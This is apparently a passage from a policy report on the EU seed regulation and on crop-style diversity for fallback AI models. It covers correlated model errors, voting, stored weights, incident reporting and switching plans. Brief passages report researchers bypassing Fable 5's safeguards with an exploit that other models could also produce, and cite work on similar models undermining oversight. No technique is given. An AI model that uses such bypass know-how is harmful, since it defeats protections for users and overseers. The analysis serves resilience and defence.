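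Meshaka (2026) reports in *Controversial ‘seeds’ regulation set for adoption*, written for the French campaigning outlet Inf'OGM, that a new category of locally adapted varieties will not need official DUS tests. Conservation networks may trade unregistered seed for conservation, and amateur gardeners may buy small packets of it. The regulation does not cover gene banks. Heterogeneous material stays under the organic law, according to Food Ingredients First's *Organic farmers fear patents will undermine biodiversity wins in new seed law*. Parliament has also approved amendments to that law, but the changes reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens organic logo rules for imports, doubles exemptions for small sellers* concern imports and small shops.

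The reform leaves the route for mainstream varieties much as it was. Euroseeds (2026), the seed industry's association, welcomed the deal as "a conservative approach in the true meaning of the word" because it keeps registration, performance tests and seed-quality rules. ARCHE NOAH complains that official tests will still use pesticides and synthetic fertilizer. Spraying trial plots hides much of the advantage of a disease-resistant variety. Some countries also run unsprayed plots, and the Swiss example shows that a testing system can rely on them.

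Farmers may exchange their own seed only in small quantities, locally and without payment, and not at all for some crops, including potatoes. The peasant farmers' organization ECVC wants the whole text rejected because of such restrictions. Seed companies and the main farm unions reply that every buyer needs seed of known identity and quality. Uncertified seed can carry diseases, especially in potatoes, but a ban on exchange makes it harder for farmers to keep uncommon varieties in use.

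ARCHE NOAH worries more about patents. A separate regulation, which Meshaka describes as recently adopted, loosens the rules for gene-edited crops, and the association expects large companies to patent traits such as virus resistance and push smaller breeders out of the market. If that happened, the choice of resistance genes farmers can buy might rest with fewer companies. But gene editing could help breeders develop new resistance faster.

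Parliament's agriculture committee approved the seed regulation on June 29, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on July 8. Meshaka expected the full Parliament to vote in September or October. The Council must then formally adopt the text. The rules will apply four years after they enter into force, so European farmers will buy seed under the old directives until at least late 2030.

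## Ways of keeping diverse fallback AI models, drawn from the crop cases

Many companies build their products on large language models, which are AI systems that produce text and computer code. They rent these models from a handful of developers. A customer normally uses the model over the internet and has no copy of it, so the developer, a reseller or a government can cut off access. Even if a customer rents from several developers, the models may make the same mistakes.

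In a 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan compared this kind of uniformity to crop monoculture, calling the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". They showed that each firm can gain by adopting the most accurate algorithm while the firms' decisions get worse overall, much as a district can lose when every farm plants the best wheat variety.

### Models withdrawn in 2026

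Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the suspension at 18 days. Few services can have depended on a model that was three days old, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models. Losing a model after a year of use would be much more disruptive.

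In August OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI extended access when the proposed November 12 cutoff arrived, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and dropped the plan on December 2. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new agreement adds protections covering how the tool, now called Grok Build, may use the models.

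Most withdrawals are routine. Developers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and the warning they give varies a great deal.

| Withdrawal | Warning to customers |
|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot, a coding tool | 32 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Anthropic | 61 days |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor (plan later dropped) | 76 days |
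| GPT-5 and o3, by OpenAI | 6 months |

A reseller can drop a model before its developer does. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop Opus 4.6 on September 1, but Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to keep it until at least February 2027. GitHub suggested a newer Claude model in place of each Claude model it dropped, so customers who followed the advice stayed with the same developer. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models from December 1, 2026. This is harder to notice than a dropped model because the customer's software keeps working, though its answers can change.

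### How often models fail together

Suppose two models each give a wrong answer on 10% of tasks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of tasks. If their errors are correlated, the formula is

both wrong = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where p is the failure rate of each model and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

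| Correlation | Both models wrong | Chance the second is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models from nine developers on a mixed set of questions, and 0.38 on a harder set. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated, at 0.53 and 0.40, so switching developers added little independence.

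Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail together. If three models each fail 10% of the time and every pair fails together 5.5% of the time, all three could fail together on anything from 1% to 5.5% of tasks. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and every model got the same 17 problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. The study is a single-author preprint and the count is small, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail the same problem.

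Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers, designs and sizes. Twenty models that rated 1,800 pairings of résumés with job descriptions showed the same pattern.

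In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer.

This makes it harder to have both the best model and an independent fallback, but more capable models also make fewer mistakes. If two models each fail 2% of the time with a correlation of 0.8, both fail on 1.6% of tasks, far less than the 5.5% in the first example. Similarly, complex races of barley mildew could gain a larger share of a much smaller total amount of mildew.

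Some published error correlations make AI models look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, even sensible forecasters who reasoned separately would err in the same direction when an event surprised them all, which would raise the correlation.

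### Choosing a fallback by its mistakes

Fallback models from different developers may fail in the same way, just as different crop varieties may share a resistance gene. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 7 percentage points in one dataset and 2 in the other. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how models behave and checking the results against the failures that matter.

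For a company, this means running candidate models on its own tasks and recording which tasks each one fails. The best choice depends on what the fallback is for. Suppose the main model fails 10% of tasks. Candidate B fails 8% of tasks, including 7% that the main model also fails. Candidate C fails 12%, including only 3% that the main model also fails. If the main model is withdrawn, B is the better replacement because it fails fewer tasks. If the second model is used to catch the main model's mistakes, C is better because both fail on only 3% of tasks.

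### Which crop methods have published equivalents

Researchers and developers have already tried some of these arrangements for their own reasons. Others are inferences from the crop cases.

| Crop method | Version for AI models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Variety mixture | Several unlike models working at once | Published experiments |
| Multiline | One model family with varied safeguards | Inference, with one partial example |
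| Gene zones | Different main models for different sectors | Inference |
| Gene bank | Older or independent models, stored and kept runnable | Developers' commitments on storage; inference on testing and outside copies |
| Rust monitoring | Shared reports of failures | Company proposals and laws; inference on a standard test set |

### A mixture of unlike models

Several models can answer the same task and vote. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues also gained reliability by combining models, but the gain was less than half what it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the instructions.

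Voting can also be worse than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, but the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average and could outvote the correct ones. Similarly, wheat mixtures usually beat the average of their varieties but not the best one.

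Chen also tested software that tries to send each question to the model most likely to get it right. The most successful version scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for always using the best model, and the difference was within the margin of error. Three other, more elaborate versions did no better than the best model. Running several models on each task multiplies the cost, so a vote makes most sense where mistakes are serious and the models fail on different tasks.

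A cheaper mixture divides the work among models instead of having each model repeat it. Cursor offered models from several developers, and its chief executive said that OpenAI served 5% of its customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Losing OpenAI would have hurt those customers but left most of the service running. But Cursor has to adapt and test its software for every model it offers. It also needs spare capacity, because if three developers each handle a third of the work and one drops out, the other two must each handle 50% more.

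Dividing the work among different models also limits the damage from a security weakness that affects only one of them, much as a rust race can infect only some plants in a mixture. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that some weaknesses carry over between models, partly because developers train on overlapping public data. It adds that even very different models will all go wrong if they work from the same faulty instructions.

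### One model family with varied safeguards

A multiline keeps the crop uniform and varies only its resistance. The AI equivalent would keep one underlying model and vary the safeguards around it, such as classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Customers would get nearly the same answers from every version, so their software would need little adjustment. The developer would still have to build, test and maintain each set of safeguards.

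Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a partial example. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. The government's order came after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The difference in safeguards did not protect customers, because both models came from the same developer and the order covered both.

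Safeguards are quick to replace, however. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic now tells users when Fable 5's safeguards block a request and sends the request to its older model Opus 4.8, an inexpensive fallback within the same family.

The family's shared mistakes are harder to fix. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten copies of one model that traded forecasts with one another. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. The effective number of independent forecasters is

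n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

which for ten copies gives 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The experiment measured forecasting mistakes, so it does not show how well varied safeguards would hold up against attempts to bypass them.

### Different models for different sectors

Gene zones gave each region its own resistance genes. Similarly, hospitals, banks and power companies could each rely mainly on a different model and keep another sector's model in reserve. Suppose each model has a 3% chance of a serious failure in a year, independent of the others. If all three sectors share one model, there is a 3% chance that they all lose it together. If each has its own, the chance that all three models fail in the same year drops to about 0.003%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 8.7%. Zones make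 simultaneous failures less likely but leave the expected number of sector failures unchanged.

That trade is worth making if a failure in all sectors at once would do far more than three times the damage of a failure in one. But the oat zones were also meant to slow the rust by making it pass through crops with different genes. A faulty answer in a hospital can do harm elsewhere without passing through a bank, so much of the biological reasoning doesn't apply to AI models.

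Someone would also have to assign models to sectors, and some sectors would get a worse model than they could buy today. North American oat breeders never made their zones binding, though they had fewer people to persuade. Models from different developers may also be subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A sector that wanted protection from such restrictions would need a model whose developer answers to another government, or one that it runs itself.

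### Stored models that still run

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a low-cost first step. Serving models to customers is much more expensive, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

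A few retired models remain in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise this for other models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. When a model is shut down, the versions that customers have trained further on their own data are normally shut down too.

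Stored model weights don't lose vigor as seed does, and copying them takes far less time than multiplying seed. But running them requires suitable chips, working software and people who know how to use them. A usable bank would therefore run each stored model on current tasks at intervals and check that its safeguards still work, much as gene banks test and regrow their seed. These runs would use some of the capacity that developers free by retiring old models.

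The larger gap is the lack of an outside copy. ICARDA recovered its seed because duplicates were in Svalbard. Anthropic's promise ends if the company does, and customers can't retrieve the weights. Holding copies elsewhere would make theft of a powerful model easier. For most customers, the practical alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. TecAdmin points out that nobody can retire a model running on the customer's own server, but the customer has to pay for the hardware and security and may have to accept a weaker model.

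### Shared incident reports

Wheat laboratories identify a rust race by testing it on a standard set of wheat lines. Anthropic did something similar with the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. Their report included a demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tested could produce it, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous, so it would be better for an independent laboratory to run such tests. The laboratory could use a standard set of models to tell users which fallbacks share a newly found weakness.

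Anthropic is drafting a scale for such reports with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant cases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a 2025 California law has a similar requirement for the largest developers. These reports go to the authorities, so a company choosing a fallback may learn little from them.

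Sharing has risks too. Publishing the details of a weakness can help attackers, and the report on Fable 5 led to the suspension of two models. An early warning also helps little if no alternative is available, as Ethiopian wheat growers found in 2013.

### Tested switching plans

Financial regulators have done the most to turn concerns about dependence on suppliers into legal requirements. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from major economies, warned in 2024 that reliance on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system less stable. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to assess the risk of depending heavily on one technology supplier, and to write and test exit plans for services that support critical functions. These rules would normally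 cover an AI model rented for such a function.

OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the old and the new model and compare answers, speed and cost before switching. This works when a customer has six months' notice, but Fable 5 customers had none. A company that wants to be ready for a sudden withdrawal has to do the comparison beforehand and repeat it whenever either model changes. Continuously sending the fallback a small share of real work would also reveal problems that a yearly test could miss, but the company would have to maintain two systems.

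Even a well-tested fallback plan can fail if everyone has the same one. When Victoria oats failed, nearly all of Iowa's farmers switched to Bond-derived varieties, which rust then attacked. If most banks named the same second model, its developer might not have capacity for them all at once, and any flaw in the model would affect every bank that switched to it. A regulator could check for this by collecting the exit plans and counting how many firms name each fallback.
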